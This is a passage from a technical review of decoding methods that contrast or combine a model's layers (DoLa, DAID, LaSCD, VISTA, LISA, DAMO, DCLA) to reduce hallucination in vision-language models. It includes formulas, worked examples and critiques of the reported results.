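To see whether this was typical, the researchers asked LLaMA-7B who was the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize, and in which year. At each word of the answer, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the last layer's prediction and those of earlier layers. The divergence stayed very high far into the network for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986". For words like "was" and "the", and for words copied from the question, it became very small from the middle layers on.

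A larger check on about 3,250 news sentences gave a similar result. When the next token belonged to a name, the layer that differed most from the last layer was one of layers 22 to 30 in 58% of cases. For other tokens the figure was 22%, and the most different layer was usually layer 0, the input word embedding. So predictions of names are often still changing in the last third of the network, but the measurement doesn't show whether they become more accurate.

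### How DoLa computes its scores

Write $p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(\phi(h_\ell))$ for the logit lens prediction at layer $\ell$. At each step DoLa does the following:

1. Compare the last layer's prediction with those of a set $J$ of earlier layers, and select the layer $S$ with the largest divergence.
2. Keep only the tokens whose probability at the last layer is at least a fraction $\tau$ of the top token's. The default is $\tau = 0.1$.
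3. Score each remaining token by its log-probability at the last layer minus its log-probability at layer $S$, and apply softmax.

In symbols,

$$S = \arg\max_{\ell \in J} \ \mathrm{JSD}(p_N \,\|\, p_\ell), \qquad C = \{x : p_N(x) \ge \tau \max_u p_N(u)\},$$

$$\text{score}(x) = \log p_N(x) - \log p_S(x) \ \text{ if } x \in C, \quad \text{and } -\infty \text{ otherwise.}$$

The set $J$ depends on the task. For a 32-layer model, it contains the even-numbered layers from either 0 to 15 or 16 to 31. Chuang and colleagues chose between the two ranges using validation data. The upper range did better for short factual answers, and the lower range did better for long passages and reasoning.

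Step 2 is the adaptive plausibility constraint, which DoLa takes from earlier work on contrasting a large model with a small one. It excludes nonsense words whose tiny probabilities are unstable, and so keeps them from displacing easy words on which the layers agree. Suppose the sentence so far makes "of" nearly certain, with a probability of 0.98 at the earlier layer and 0.99 at the last. Its score is log(0.99/0.98), or about 0.01. A stray token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 scores log 10, or about 2.3, and would be chosen instead without the constraint. The constraint removes it because 0.001 is far below a tenth of 0.99.

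Unlike DeCo's candidate set, the constraint actually forbids every other word.

### What DoLa achieved on text

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa raised the share of LLaMA-7B's answers that were both truthful and informative from 26.9% to 40.8%. Across four model sizes, up to 65 billion parameters, the gain was 12 to 17 points. For example, DoLa corrected the 33-billion-parameter model's answer about when the Declaration of Independence was officially signed from July 4, 1776 to August 2, 1776. Gains on reasoning tests were smaller, at 1 to 4 points on StrategyQA. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three larger models gained 1 to 3 points and the smallest lost 0.3.

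The method adds only 1% to 8% to the time per token. It also tends to repeat earlier sentences, which the researchers countered with a repetition penalty.

One control in the DoLa paper tested whether the choice of layer matters by replacing the most divergent layer with a random one. The test used FACTOR, where the model must pick the true continuation of a passage. For the three larger models, the random layer did worse than no correction. With LLaMA-7B, however, it raised accuracy on the news questions from 58.3% to 60.0%, nearly half of DoLa's gain. The paper describes the random layer as worse than the baseline throughout, but its own table shows otherwise for the 7-billion-parameter model. Most tests on images use a language model of this size.

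The other control applied DoLa to GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller model, and accuracy on the same news questions fell from 41.0% to 22.2%. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that small models store too little factual knowledge for their layers to differ usefully.

### Which words subtraction repairs

The bird and umbrella example shows how far apart the two views are. Assume that DoLa selects the same earlier layer as DeCo did, with the same logits. Subtracting logits instead of log-probabilities shifts every score by the same constant, so the outcome is

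| Token | Last layer | Earlier layer | After subtraction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.69 |
| umbrella | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| kite | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |

The subtraction increases the lead of "bird" over "umbrella" from 0.4 to 2.4. "Umbrella", the correct word, also falls behind "kite", which just passes the plausibility constraint with a last-layer probability of 0.075 against a threshold of 0.055.

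Subtraction gives the right answer when the earlier layer's scores are different. Suppose the last layer scores "Seattle" at 5.0 and "Olympia" at 4.6, the same gap as before, but the earlier layer scores them at 4.0 and 1.0. Subtraction leaves 1.0 for "Seattle" and 3.6 for "Olympia". DeCo's addition at a strength of 0.6 would give about 7.3 and 5.2, increasing the lead of the wrong answer.

Subtraction puts the right word first if its lead over the wrong word, counting a deficit as a negative lead, is larger at the last layer than at the earlier one. Addition does so if the right word's lead at the earlier layer is large enough to outweigh its deficit at the last. In both examples the wrong word leads by 0.4 at the last layer, so subtraction succeeds only if the wrong word leads by more than 0.4 at the earlier layer. Addition at a strength of about 0.5, as in the umbrella example, succeeds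 only if the right word leads by more than about 0.8 at the earlier layer. If the gap at the earlier layer falls between these two limits, neither method corrects the error.

Subtraction can also make a correct answer wrong when both layers rank it first. If "umbrella" leads by 3.0 at the earlier layer and by 2.0 at the last, subtraction leaves it behind by 1.0. The plausibility constraint prevents this only when the last layer gives the right word more than ten times the probability of its rival, a lead of about 2.3.

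### DoLa on images without changes

Several groups have run DoLa on vision-language models as a baseline. In the DeCo paper's tests, it slightly raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained an invented object but lowered InstructBLIP's share from 58.8% to 48.4%. *Spotlight and Shadow* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that DoLa lowered this share from 49.6% to 47.1% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 32.8% to 31.3% for its successor, LLaVA-NeXT. *When Looking Is Not Enough* reports that DoLa raised average F1 on POPE from 79.3 to 80.8 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 78.0 to 79.8 for InstructBLIP.

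These changes are small except in InstructBLIP's captions, and the two caption results for LLaVA-1.5 have opposite signs. Subtracting the most divergent layer doesn't severely hurt these models, but it doesn't reliably increase the image's influence on their output either. DoLa's rule for choosing a layer doesn't use the image, and the adaptations below mostly try to add visual information.

### Tri-layer decoding: subtract one layer and add another

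Back, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking for Factuality*, keep DoLa's subtraction and add a third layer that they expect to be well grounded in the image. To find it, they paste a CAPTCHA, a distorted string of characters, into the bottom-right corner of the image at 80% opacity and ask the model, "What is the last captcha number in the image?" The string is "f6ww8", so the correct answer is 8. They then use the logit lens to compute the probability of the correct answer at every layer. The layer where this probability rises most over the previous layer becomes the visual layer, $V$.

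The other layer, $S$, is again the one whose prediction diverges most from the last layer's, out of 20 candidates. With the plausibility constraint in place, the score is

$$\text{corrected logits} = \phi(h_N) - \phi(h_S) + \lambda \, \phi(h_V).$$

In the running example, let $V$ be the earlier layer that favoured "umbrella", and let $S$ be a layer that weakly favours "bird", with logits of 1.5 for "bird", 0.5 for "umbrella" and 1.0 for "kite". With $\lambda = 1$, subtracting $S$ raises "umbrella" by 1.0 relative to "bird", and adding $V$ raises it by another 2.0, so "umbrella" wins by 2.6.

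On POPE questions about COCO images, the method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 82.0% to 87.0% and its F1 from 80.4 to 86.7. On AMBER's description task, it cut the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions with an invented object from 31.0% to 19.2%, and coverage rose from 44.5% to 47.2%. That share fell less for InstructBLIP, from 31.1% to 26.8%, and for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, a stronger and more recent model, from 18.2% to 16.5%.

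Back and colleagues also tested the two layers separately, which makes their paper unusually useful for the dispute over the sign. The figures here are POPE accuracies averaged over the three kinds of question:

| Model | Greedy search | Subtract only | Add only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.7 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 83.8 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.6 |

Greedy search reaches 83.7% here, higher than the 82.0% baseline in the headline comparison, so the headline gain is about a third smaller against this baseline. For the smaller model, adding the visual layer alone works as well as the full method, but for the larger one, the two corrections work better together than either does alone.

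Subtraction and addition helped most on different kinds of question, which the averages don't show. On adversarial questions, subtraction alone improved the 13-billion-parameter model by 3.2 points and addition alone by 0.8. On random questions, addition alone improved it by 4.9 points and subtraction alone by 1.6. Back and colleagues interpret this to mean that subtraction counters learned associations between objects, while addition strengthens the visual evidence.

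It is less clear that the eye test finds a layer rich in visual information. In the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5, it selected layer 29 or 31 about 90% of the time. The paper calls these mid-depth layers, but they are almost at the end of the network. The rise in probability may only mark the point where the answer takes a form the output head can decode. Still, the choice of layer matters in some way. When the researchers made the watermark invisible, the test mostly selected layer 31 or the last layer, and accuracy fell to 83.4%, about the same as greedy search.

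The weight $\lambda$ also varied by dataset, from 1.0 on COCO to 0.5 and 0.1 on two others. At 0.1, the method is almost pure subtraction.

The added computation takes less time than running the whole model a second time for every token. Back and colleagues measured 26.9 tokens per second, compared with 32.9 for ordinary decoding and 18.0 for VCD, though on only ten samples.

### Dual-anchor decoding: follow the attention to the image

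Wu and colleagues choose layers using attention weights, which the model already computes, rather than by eye. Attention assigns a weight to every earlier position. At each layer, they add up the weights on image tokens and average over the layer's attention heads (the parallel units that each compute their own weights) to get the layer's visual attention score. The layer with the highest score is the Spotlight, $V$. The Shadow, $S$, is the layer with the lowest score among those before the Spotlight. Wu and colleagues reason that the first layers can't yet connect image features to words and so rely on language patterns.

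Their method, Dual-Anchor Introspective Decoding (DAID), computes

$$\text{corrected logits} = (1 + \beta)\left[\phi(h_N) + \alpha \, \phi(h_V)\right] - \beta \, \phi(h_S),$$

with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$. Multiplied out, the last layer has a weight of 1.2, the Spotlight 0.96 and the Shadow −0.2. In the running example, with the same $V$ and $S$ as before, "umbrella" overtakes "bird" by 1.64. The addition moves it 1.92 towards that result and the subtraction only 0.2. The method is mostly DeCo with a different rule for choosing the layer.

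In the sample generations the researchers plotted for LLaVA-1.5, the Shadow was always one of layers 0 to 7 and the Spotlight one of layers 20 to 26. In one of their cases, the model is about to write that a person is reading a book, but the person is using a laptop. DAID subtracts layer 2 and adds layer 25, which raises the probability of the correct phrase from 15.4% to 39.6%.

When the Shadow was not required to come before the Spotlight, POPE accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 dropped from 85.1% to 83.1%. A later layer with little attention to the image is evidently a bad one to subtract. This fits the simple rule above if such layers often still favour the right word.

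For LLaVA-1.5, DAID reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 49.6% to 35.9%, and for LLaVA-NeXT from 32.8% to 24.2%. Gains elsewhere were smaller, with POPE F1 rising by 1.9 points for InstructBLIP and 0.9 for Qwen2-VL. Decoding took about 1.3 times as long as normal. The plausibility threshold was 0.1 for most tests but 0.9 for POPE, where the correction can change an answer only if "yes" and "no" are nearly tied.

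Wu and colleagues conclude from an ablation that the subtraction is indispensable. In their table, 48.9% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contain an invented object without the subtraction (the Shadow), compared with 38.1% without the added intermediate layer (the Spotlight). If these figures are right, adding an intermediate layer barely helps by itself, which would contradict DeCo's results.

The labels in the ablation table may be wrong. The paper also reports a sweep over $\beta$, in which setting $\beta = 0$ removes the Shadow. POPE accuracy and F1 are then 84.57 and 84.99, exactly the figures that the ablation table gives for removing the Spotlight. The same match appears for LLaVA-NeXT. In a sweep over $\alpha$, accuracy is 83.44% at $\alpha = 0.4$ and higher at 0.6 and 0.8, so one would expect it to be below 83.44% at $\alpha = 0$, which removes the Spotlight. The table's 82.79% for removing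 the Shadow fits that trend, but its 84.57% for removing the Spotlight does not. Most likely, the table's two rows are swapped. If so, adding the Spotlight accounts for most of the improvement, as the weights in the formula would suggest.

### LaSCD: follow the shape of the attention

According to *When Looking Is Not Enough*, a model can attend heavily to the image and still answer wrongly, so the amount of attention is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. The paper's method, Laplacian-Spectral Contrastive Decoding (LaSCD), uses the shape of the attention instead. At each layer, it arranges the attention weights on the image tokens as a map of the image, 24 by 24 patches for LLaVA-1.5, and measures how jagged the map is.

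The measure is the discrete Laplacian. For each patch, it takes the sum of the weights of the four neighbouring patches and subtracts four times the patch's own weight. If a patch and its neighbours all have a weight of 0.002, the result is zero. If the patch has 0.010 and its neighbours 0.002, the result is −0.032. LaSCD squares these numbers, adds them up over the map, takes the square root and averages over the attention heads. The layer with the highest value, out of layers 8 to 29, is the one to subtract, $S$. The layer with the lowest value is the one to add, $V$, if the method adds a layer at all:

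$$\text{corrected logits} = (1 + \alpha)\,\phi(h_N) - \alpha\,\phi(h_S) + \beta \, m_V \, \phi(h_V),$$

where $m_V$ is DeCo's confidence factor, here for layer $V$. The researchers expect the wrong answer to take hold around the jagged layer and the right one to surface briefly at the smooth layer. They back this with a geometrical argument: attention on one compact region is smooth except at its edge, and the same attention scattered over several fragments has more edge.

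That argument depends on the total amount of attention being fixed, but the algorithm's score doesn't correct for the total. If every weight on the image doubles, the score doubles. All else equal, LaSCD tends to subtract layers that attend to the image a lot and add layers that attend to it little. DAID does the reverse. Both methods report improvements, so at least one may improve results for reasons other than its explanation based on attention.

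The subtraction is very light by default, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0$. It overturns a wrong word only if the word's lead at layer $S$ is more than eleven times its lead at the last layer. In the running example, "bird" leads by 0.4 at the end, so it would have to lead by more than 4.4 at $S$. It leads there by only 1.0, so it still wins. If the wrong word's lead keeps growing after layer $S$, the subtraction strengthens the error. This is plausible, since the paper describes the jagged layer as roughly where the wrong answer begins to rise.

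For captions the researchers set $\beta$ to 0.6, which makes the formula much more like DeCo's. Their ablation on LLaVA-1.5 again tests the two parts separately. The uncorrected model put an invented object in 50.0% of its captions. Subtraction alone reduced this to 47.0%, addition alone to 43.4%, and both together to 40.6%. With addition alone, the captions mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the pictures. With both parts, they mentioned 77.6% of the objects, against 77.1% without correction, and were as long as before.

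Selecting layers by total image attention gave 48.0% in the same test, so the shape seems to carry information that the total lacks. LaSCD also raised LLaVA-1.5's overall score on HallusionBench, a test of visual reasoning and illusions, from 41.5% to 46.2%.

The results of the three multimodal methods are hard to compare directly because their starting points differ. For LLaVA-1.5-7B they are:

| Test | Tri-layer decoding | DAID | LaSCD |
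|---|---|---|---|
| POPE F1 | 80.4 → 86.7 | 82.2 → 85.9 | 79.3 → 87.0 |
| CHAIR per caption | not reported | 49.6 → 35.9 | 50.0 → 40.6 |
| MME hallucination subtasks | 509.3 → 653.3 | 559.5 → 633.7 | 643.3 → 670.0 |

The uncorrected model should get about the same MME score in every paper, but its scores span 134 points. DAID's corrected model scores below LaSCD's uncorrected one. The method with the lowest baseline shows the largest gain, and the one with the highest baseline shows the smallest. On POPE, all three corrected scores lie between 85.9 and 87.0, close to the average of 85.9 that Liu and colleagues measured for the uncorrected model. LaSCD gains almost eight points on POPE by subtracting a tenth of one layer, but much of that gain is probably due to its low baseline.

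### Contrasting layers of the image encoder

*VaLiD* (2024) places the fault one stage earlier, in the image encoder, where earlier layers may retain key features that later layers distort before the image reaches the language model. The method uses the uncertainty of the model's predictions to select hidden layers of the encoder, fuses them, and contrasts the resulting next-word scores with the ordinary ones. Its premise is closer to DeCo's than to DoLa's, since it assumes the earlier layers hold better information. It also covers errors that none of the other methods can correct, because no layer of the language model can supply the umbrella if the image tokens have already lost it.

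### Which layers count as early

Describing layers only as "early" hides much of the disagreement, so the table lists the layers that each method uses in a 32-layer language model, and their weights when the last layer's weight is set to 1.

| Method | Subtracts | Adds | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa | most divergent of layers 0–15 or 16–31 | nothing | −1 |
| DeCo | nothing | most confident of layers 20–28 | up to +0.6 |
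| Tri-layer decoding | most divergent of 20 candidates | mostly layer 29 or 31 | −1 and +0.1 to +1 |
| DAID | least image attention, layers 0–7 | most image attention, layers 20–26 | −0.17 and +0.8 |
| LaSCD | most jagged of layers 8–29 | smoothest of layers 8–29, optional | −0.09 and up to +0.55 |

DAID subtracts the lowest layers and DeCo never adds them, so they don't really conflict over these layers. DoLa's lower half falls in the same region. A method can consistently subtract layer 2 and add layer 25.

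The conflict concerns layers from about 16 to 30. DoLa used this half of the network for TruthfulQA. When Chuang and colleagues tried a version with one fixed layer, they used validation to select layer 30 for LLaMA-7B, which counts as "early" only because it comes before the last layer. DeCo's range of 20 to 28 falls inside the half that DoLa used. LaSCD takes both its layers from nearly the same range, and assumes that one favours the error and the other the truth.

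Both camps blame the language prior, but they place it in different layers. Chuang and colleagues think that earlier layers hold superficial patterns of language and that later layers add facts about the world. Wang and colleagues think the prior acts in the last few layers. These claims are compatible if the late layers add what is usually true. That would give the right answer to a question about a state capital, but it may also make the model mention a fork when a photograph shows broccoli without one.

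The sign given to an earlier layer would then depend on the word. A caption contains both kinds of word, since naming the city in a photograph of a famous building requires a fact from training, while naming the objects in front of the building requires the image. None of the formulas distinguishes between the two kinds, and each has its signs fixed in advance. DeCo's choice of layers 20 to 28 was right in about 62% of the cases that Wang and colleagues checked. The corresponding figure for subtraction would be how often the wrong word has a larger lead at the subtracted layer than at the last layer.

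## The view that the layers should be reconciled rather than one chosen

Most of the methods described so far could pick the wrong layer, as DeCo could when it chooses its single anchor layer. Four methods from 2025 and 2026 spread that risk by combining many layers. They range from blending the final scores to rewriting the hidden states while the model is still computing.

### VISTA: averaging the layers just before the last

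Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Life of Tokens*, began by tracking how highly a model ranks particular words while it writes. They had LLaVA-1.5 describe 500 random COCO images and asked GPT-4o to list, for each image, the words the description used correctly, the words it invented, and the words for visible things it left out. They then used the logit lens to find each word's rank among the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary at every layer and every generation step.

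As a description went on, the correct words sank in the ranking and the invented ones rose. The visible but unmentioned words stayed around rank 5,000, which the researchers consider high for words the model never writes. They also found that words for objects, attributes and relations ranked highest just before the last layer, a pattern they call early excitation. The last layer favoured function words such as "this" and "a".

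Early excitation is weak evidence about hallucination. The ranks are averages over every step of the description, and at most steps the next word doesn't name an object. When the next word should be "the", a good last layer should rank "umbrella" low. The pattern also appears in all three groups of words, including the hallucinated ones. Li and colleagues note that GPT-4o may sort words wrongly, and that ranks become less reliable further from the last layer because the output head was trained to read only that layer.

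Their method is VISTA (Visual Information Steering with Token-logit Augmentation). One of its two parts, self-logits augmentation, changes only the scores. It averages the logits of the $w$ layers before the last and blends them with the last layer's:

$$\text{corrected logits} = (1-\gamma)\,\phi(h_N) + \frac{\gamma}{w} \sum_{\ell=N-w}^{N-1} \phi(h_\ell).$$

With the default settings, $w = 5$ and $\gamma = 0.3$, the window covers layers 27 to 31 of a 32-layer model. The method doesn't search for the best layer or limit itself to candidate tokens.

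For greedy search, this is the same as adding the window's average at a strength of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. In the umbrella example, "bird" leads by 0.4 at the last layer, so "umbrella" needs an average lead of more than 0.93 across the window. Suppose the lead of "umbrella" shrinks from layer to layer, from 2.5 to 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 and −0.4. The average is 1.02, so "umbrella" narrowly wins. It would have won comfortably with layer 27 alone, while using only layer 31 would have left the error in place.

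VISTA and DoLa have different aims as well as opposite signs. DoLa subtracts an earlier layer to make true statements more likely. VISTA adds late layers to promote content words over function words, and nothing in its formula favours correct objects over incorrect ones.

An ablation supports this. At $\gamma = 0.3$, 62.0% of captions contained an invented object when the window was layer 31 alone, 49.2% with layers 29 to 31, and 42.8% with layers 27 to 31. The layer just before the last, where meaningful words peak, was therefore the worst of the three windows when used alone. The researchers think a wider window smooths out scores that fluctuate between layers. The widest window may also help because it includes layers 27 and 28, which are within DeCo's range. The researchers say the best $\gamma$ falls as the window grows, but in their results it rose from 0.1 for one layer to 0.3 for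 five.

VISTA's other part changes the hidden states. Before the answer starts, it runs the model on the prompt with the image and again without it. At each layer it subtracts one state at the last position from the other, which leaves a steering vector $v_\ell$ that should represent what the image contributed. At every later step it sets

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \lambda v_\ell$$

and rescales the result to the original length of $h_\ell$. For LLaVA-1.5, $\lambda$ is 0.17.

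With greedy search, the two parts together reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 46.4% to 20.4%, and the share of objects that were invented from 12.1% to 6.9%. The steering vector probably accounts for most of the improvement. The paper doesn't specify which model the window ablation used, but if it was LLaVA-1.5 without steering, averaging the scores accounts for less than 4 points of the 26-point drop in captions with an invented object.

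POPE is a better test of the averaging on its own. Its yes/no answers are too short for visual information to fade during generation, so the researchers cut $\lambda$ to 0.01 for this test. F1 rose from 85.6 to 86.3 with greedy search and from 82.4 to 85.5 with nucleus sampling. LLaVA-1.5's total on the full MME test rose by about 1%, from 1752 to 1772.

VISTA may also remove correct details, as in one of the paper's sample captions. Shikra, another open model, identifies Big Ben and the Houses of Parliament in a photograph and then mentions several birds. With VISTA, the caption no longer mentions the birds, but it also loses the landmark's name and describes "a towering building" with a large clock.

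### LISA: a different layer for each candidate word

Guo, Man and colleagues (2026) object in *LISA* that earlier decoding methods don't account for differences in what layers do. They divide the network into shallow layers, which preserve the input; middle layers, which combine the image and text; and deep layers, which tend to amplify unreliable signals.

The evidence for these zones is a quantity they call spectral energy. Each layer computes attention weights by comparing a query vector at one position with key vectors at others. The energy is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in the query vectors, $E^Q_\ell$, or in the key vectors, $E^K_\ell$. It is low in the shallow layers, rises through the middle ones and often spikes in the deep ones, where invented words also tend to have high probabilities. But a spike doesn't prove an error, because Guo and colleagues saw the same high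 probabilities for correct words that the model writes in pieces, such as "cake" as "c" and "ake".

LISA (Layer-wise Integration and Suppression Approach) first rescales the attention scores. It multiplies them by one factor for the queries and a matching factor for the keys:

$$\lambda^Q_\ell = 1 + \frac{\kappa}{\log(E^Q_\ell + \epsilon)}, \qquad \lambda^K_\ell = 1 + \frac{\kappa}{\log(E^K_\ell + \epsilon)},$$

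where $\kappa$ sets the strength and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The paper describes this as suppressing the deep layers, but with a positive $\kappa$ both factors are above 1 at any layer with an energy above 1. Deep layers just get a smaller boost than shallow ones. The difference is also slight because of the logarithm. With $\kappa = 1$, a layer with energies of 10,000 has its attention scores multiplied by 1.23, and one with energies of a million by 1.15.

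LISA then combines layers. It gives each layer a stability score $s_\ell = 1/(E^Q_\ell + E^K_\ell + \epsilon)$ and uses these scores as weights to average the hidden states of selected layers into one fused state. For each token $x$ in the vocabulary, it chooses an anchor from a set $\mathcal{A}$ that contains the middle layers and the fused state, and blends the anchor's logit for that token with the last layer's:

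$$\ell^*(x) = \arg\max_{\ell \in \mathcal{A}} \; s_\ell \, p_\ell(x), \qquad \text{corrected logit}(x) = (1-\beta)\,\phi(h_N)_x + \beta\,\phi(h_{\ell^*(x)})_x.$$

The default $\beta$ is 0.6, so the last layer contributes less than the anchor does.

Choosing an anchor for each token avoids relying on one layer for every word, but it also means that a wrong word is scored using its own best layer. In the earlier example, "bird" and "umbrella" have last-layer logits of 5.0 and 4.6. If both are scored using the layer where their logits are 2.0 and 4.0, "umbrella" scores higher, at 4.24 to 3.20. But if "bird" peaks at a different layer, with a logit of 3.5, and the two layers are equally stable, its score rises to 4.10 and the lead of "umbrella" shrinks from 1.04 to 0.14.

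On LLaVA-1.5, LISA reduced the share of captions with an invented object from 45.0% to 34.2% with greedy search and from 48.8% to 29.2% with beam search. Both results are almost four points lower than DeCo's. On AMBER's description task with greedy search, the share of faulty descriptions fell from 34.3% to 23.1%, and coverage fell from 48.9% to 47.2%. With beam search, coverage fell by 5.1 points, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects.

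Guo and colleagues report that LISA raises LLaVA-1.5's F1 on POPE by 4.5 points, to 86.7. They ran LISA with nucleus sampling but measured the gain from the greedy baseline of 82.2. The gain should be 3.6 points, measured from the nucleus baseline of 83.1.

To test whether the zones matter, the LISA paper compares the method with a version that scales attention equally at every layer. On Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model, average F1 on POPE with greedy search was 83.9 without correction, 84.4 with uniform scaling and 85.0 with the full method. With beam search, the figures were 84.2, 84.8 and 87.1. However, the table lists an average recall of 68.9% for the greedy baseline, which would limit F1 to 81.6 even with perfect precision, below the reported 83.9. Either the paper uses an unusual definition of one of the measures or some of its figures are wrong. The paper also doesn't test the method without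 blending logits, so the contribution of the choice for each token is unknown.

### DAMO: keeping the direction of earlier updates

*DAMO* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from DeCo's, intervenes in the hidden states themselves. As an example, the researchers give MiniGPT-4 a picture of two people skiing, ask "How many people are in this image?" and read each layer with the logit lens. The probability of "two" rises steadily until it is the leading answer, then drops sharply in the later layers, and at the last layer "two" is no longer the first choice. The researchers call the rise visual information extraction and the fall loss of visual information.

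They then collected 100 wrong answers to questions about colour, number and direction in COCO images, and 75 followed the same pattern. They conclude that the model already extracts enough from the image and that a correction needs to act only in the later layers. They didn't report how often the probability of the correct answer also dips in the later layers when the model gets the question right, so it's unclear whether the pattern is specific to errors.

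DAMO (Decoding by Accumulating Activations Momentum) borrows an idea from the training of neural networks. An optimiser with momentum keeps a running average of its past steps, so one unusual step can't change its course much. DAMO treats the layers as steps. With $F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$ as the update that layer $\ell$ would normally add, it computes

$$v_\ell = \beta\, v_{\ell-1} + (1-\beta)\, F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + v_\ell.$$

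Suppose the updates up to some late layer have each pushed the state towards "two" by about 1, and that layer now pushes it away by 3. With $\beta = 0.2$, DAMO moves the state by 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 instead of −3. However, the running average now includes the wrong push, which affects the next layer's update. If the next layer pushes away by 1, the state moves by 0.2 × (−2.2) − 0.8 × 1 = −1.24 instead of −1. The total movement away from "two" over both layers is still smaller, at 3.44 instead of 4.

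DAMO updates the running average from the first layer but applies it only after a trigger. At each layer it uses the logit lens to compute the change in the next-word probabilities, $\Delta_\ell = p_\ell - p_{\ell-1}$, and keeps a running average of these changes:

$$\hat{\Delta}_\ell = 0.7\,\hat{\Delta}_{\ell-1} + 0.3\,\Delta_\ell.$$

It then takes the cosine similarity of $\Delta_\ell$ and $\hat{\Delta}_\ell$, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The correction starts when the similarity falls below a threshold, −0.3 for LLaVA-1.5, and continues to the last layer. When the correction starts, $\beta$ also rises, from 0.05 to 0.2 for MME, to protect the average from the new updates.

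This rule can miss the most abrupt reversals, because the average already includes the change that DAMO compares with it. Suppose only two answers are possible and the running average moves 0.1 of probability per layer towards "two". If the next layer moves 0.2 away, the new average is 0.07 − 0.06 = 0.01. It still points towards "two", so the similarity is −1 and the correction starts. If the layer moves 0.3 away, the new average is 0.07 − 0.09 = −0.02. The change and the average now point the same way, so the correction doesn't start.

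On the ten perception subtasks of MME, DAMO raised LLaVA-1.5's total from 1491.7 to 1515.9, slightly below OPERA's 1518.4. Reading text in images accounted for 15 of the 24 points gained. The score for counting, the skill in the skiing example, fell from 160 to 150. On POPE questions about COCO images, accuracy rose by 0.3 points for random objects, 0.5 for popular ones and 0.7 for adversarial ones. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of 60 open-ended questions, a GPT model's overall grade rose from 75.2 to 78.1.

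### DCLA: pulling a drifting layer back

Tang, You and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations via Inter-Layer Consistency Aggregation in Large Vision-Language Models*, criticise DAMO for being sensitive to its settings and for not dealing directly with inconsistency between layers. Their method, DCLA (Decoding with Inter-layer Consistency via Layer Aggregation), compares each layer's hidden state with a reference built from all the layers before it:

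$$R_i = \sum_{j=0}^{i-1} w_j h_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{\,j-(i-1)}}{\sum_{k=0}^{i-1} e^{\,k-(i-1)}}.$$

If the cosine similarity between $h_i$ and $R_i$ is below a threshold $\tau$, DCLA replaces the state with

$$\hat{h}_i = \alpha h_i + (1-\alpha) R_i.$$

Otherwise it leaves the layer unchanged. The corrected state replaces the original as the next layer's input and in later references. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $\tau$ is 0.74 and $\alpha$ is 0.82.

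DCLA's reference depends mostly on the last few layers. In a deep layer, about 63% of its weight falls on the previous layer, 23% on the one before and 9% on the one before that. When DCLA checks layer 30, layer 20 has a weight of less than 0.01%. The reference can therefore hardly bring back evidence that faded ten layers earlier, although Tang and colleagues want it to keep such evidence available. A correction cancels 18% of the layer's latest update and about 7% of the one before. DAMO at $\beta = 0.2$ also reduces the latest update by a fifth, but it then adds a push in the earlier direction, while DCLA only cancels part of the recent updates.

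The similarity check also covers every position the model is processing. For the first word of an answer, this includes all 576 image tokens in LLaVA-1.5, so a drift at the one position that predicts the word may barely affect the result. The first word matters most on POPE and MME, whose questions need only a yes or no.

DCLA raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's MME perception total from 1491.6 to 1520.1, compared with 1513.5 for DAMO. The counting score rose from 160 to 163, and the text-reading score rose by 15 points, as it did with DAMO. On POPE with COCO images, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points, with the largest gain on adversarial questions. Gains were similarly small on two general tests. Scores rose from 50.1% to 50.6% on VizWiz, which uses noisy real-world photographs, and from 31.5% to 32.1% on MM-Vet, which covers six abilities. The reported settings were chosen in a search for the best scores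 on POPE and MME, so the POPE and MME results are probably slightly inflated.

An early experiment by Tang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers cause the damage and the correction works by restraining them, because most of the gain came without correcting those layers. The experiment applied the correction to fixed ranges of layers without any similarity check. Correcting only layers 1 to 16 scored 1516.9 on MME, nearly as high as the final method. Extending the range to layer 28 scored 1514.9, and extending it to all 32 layers reduced the score to 1404.0, well below the uncorrected model.

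### Changing the scores and changing the states

Self-logits augmentation acts after the last layer has finished, so its effect on a word can be worked out from the logits, as in the umbrella example. It influences later words only through the word it selects. Changing a hidden state has wider effects. If a method shifts the state at layer $j$ by $\delta$, and $h'$ stands for the states after the shift, the last layer's state changes by

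$$h'_N - h_N = \delta + \sum_{k=j+1}^{N} \left[ F_k(h'_{k-1}) - F_k(h_{k-1}) \right].$$

The sum is the reaction of all the later layers to the shift, and no one can predict it without running them. It may help, for example if a later layer makes good use of visual evidence that the shift restored, or it may amplify a mistake. The change also affects later words, because attention lets them draw on the altered states at earlier positions.

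The DAMO paper shows that this correction can do serious harm. Starting it at layer 0 lowered LLaVA-1.5's MME total from 1491.7 to 1230.5, and starting it at layer 10 lowered the total to 1214.8. Starting at layer 16 or later gave about the same total as no correction or slightly more. Raising the later value of $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.4 reduced the total from 1515.9 to 1384.7, and 0.6 reduced it to 1186.8. Changing only the scores can also do harm, as VISTA did with a window of one layer.

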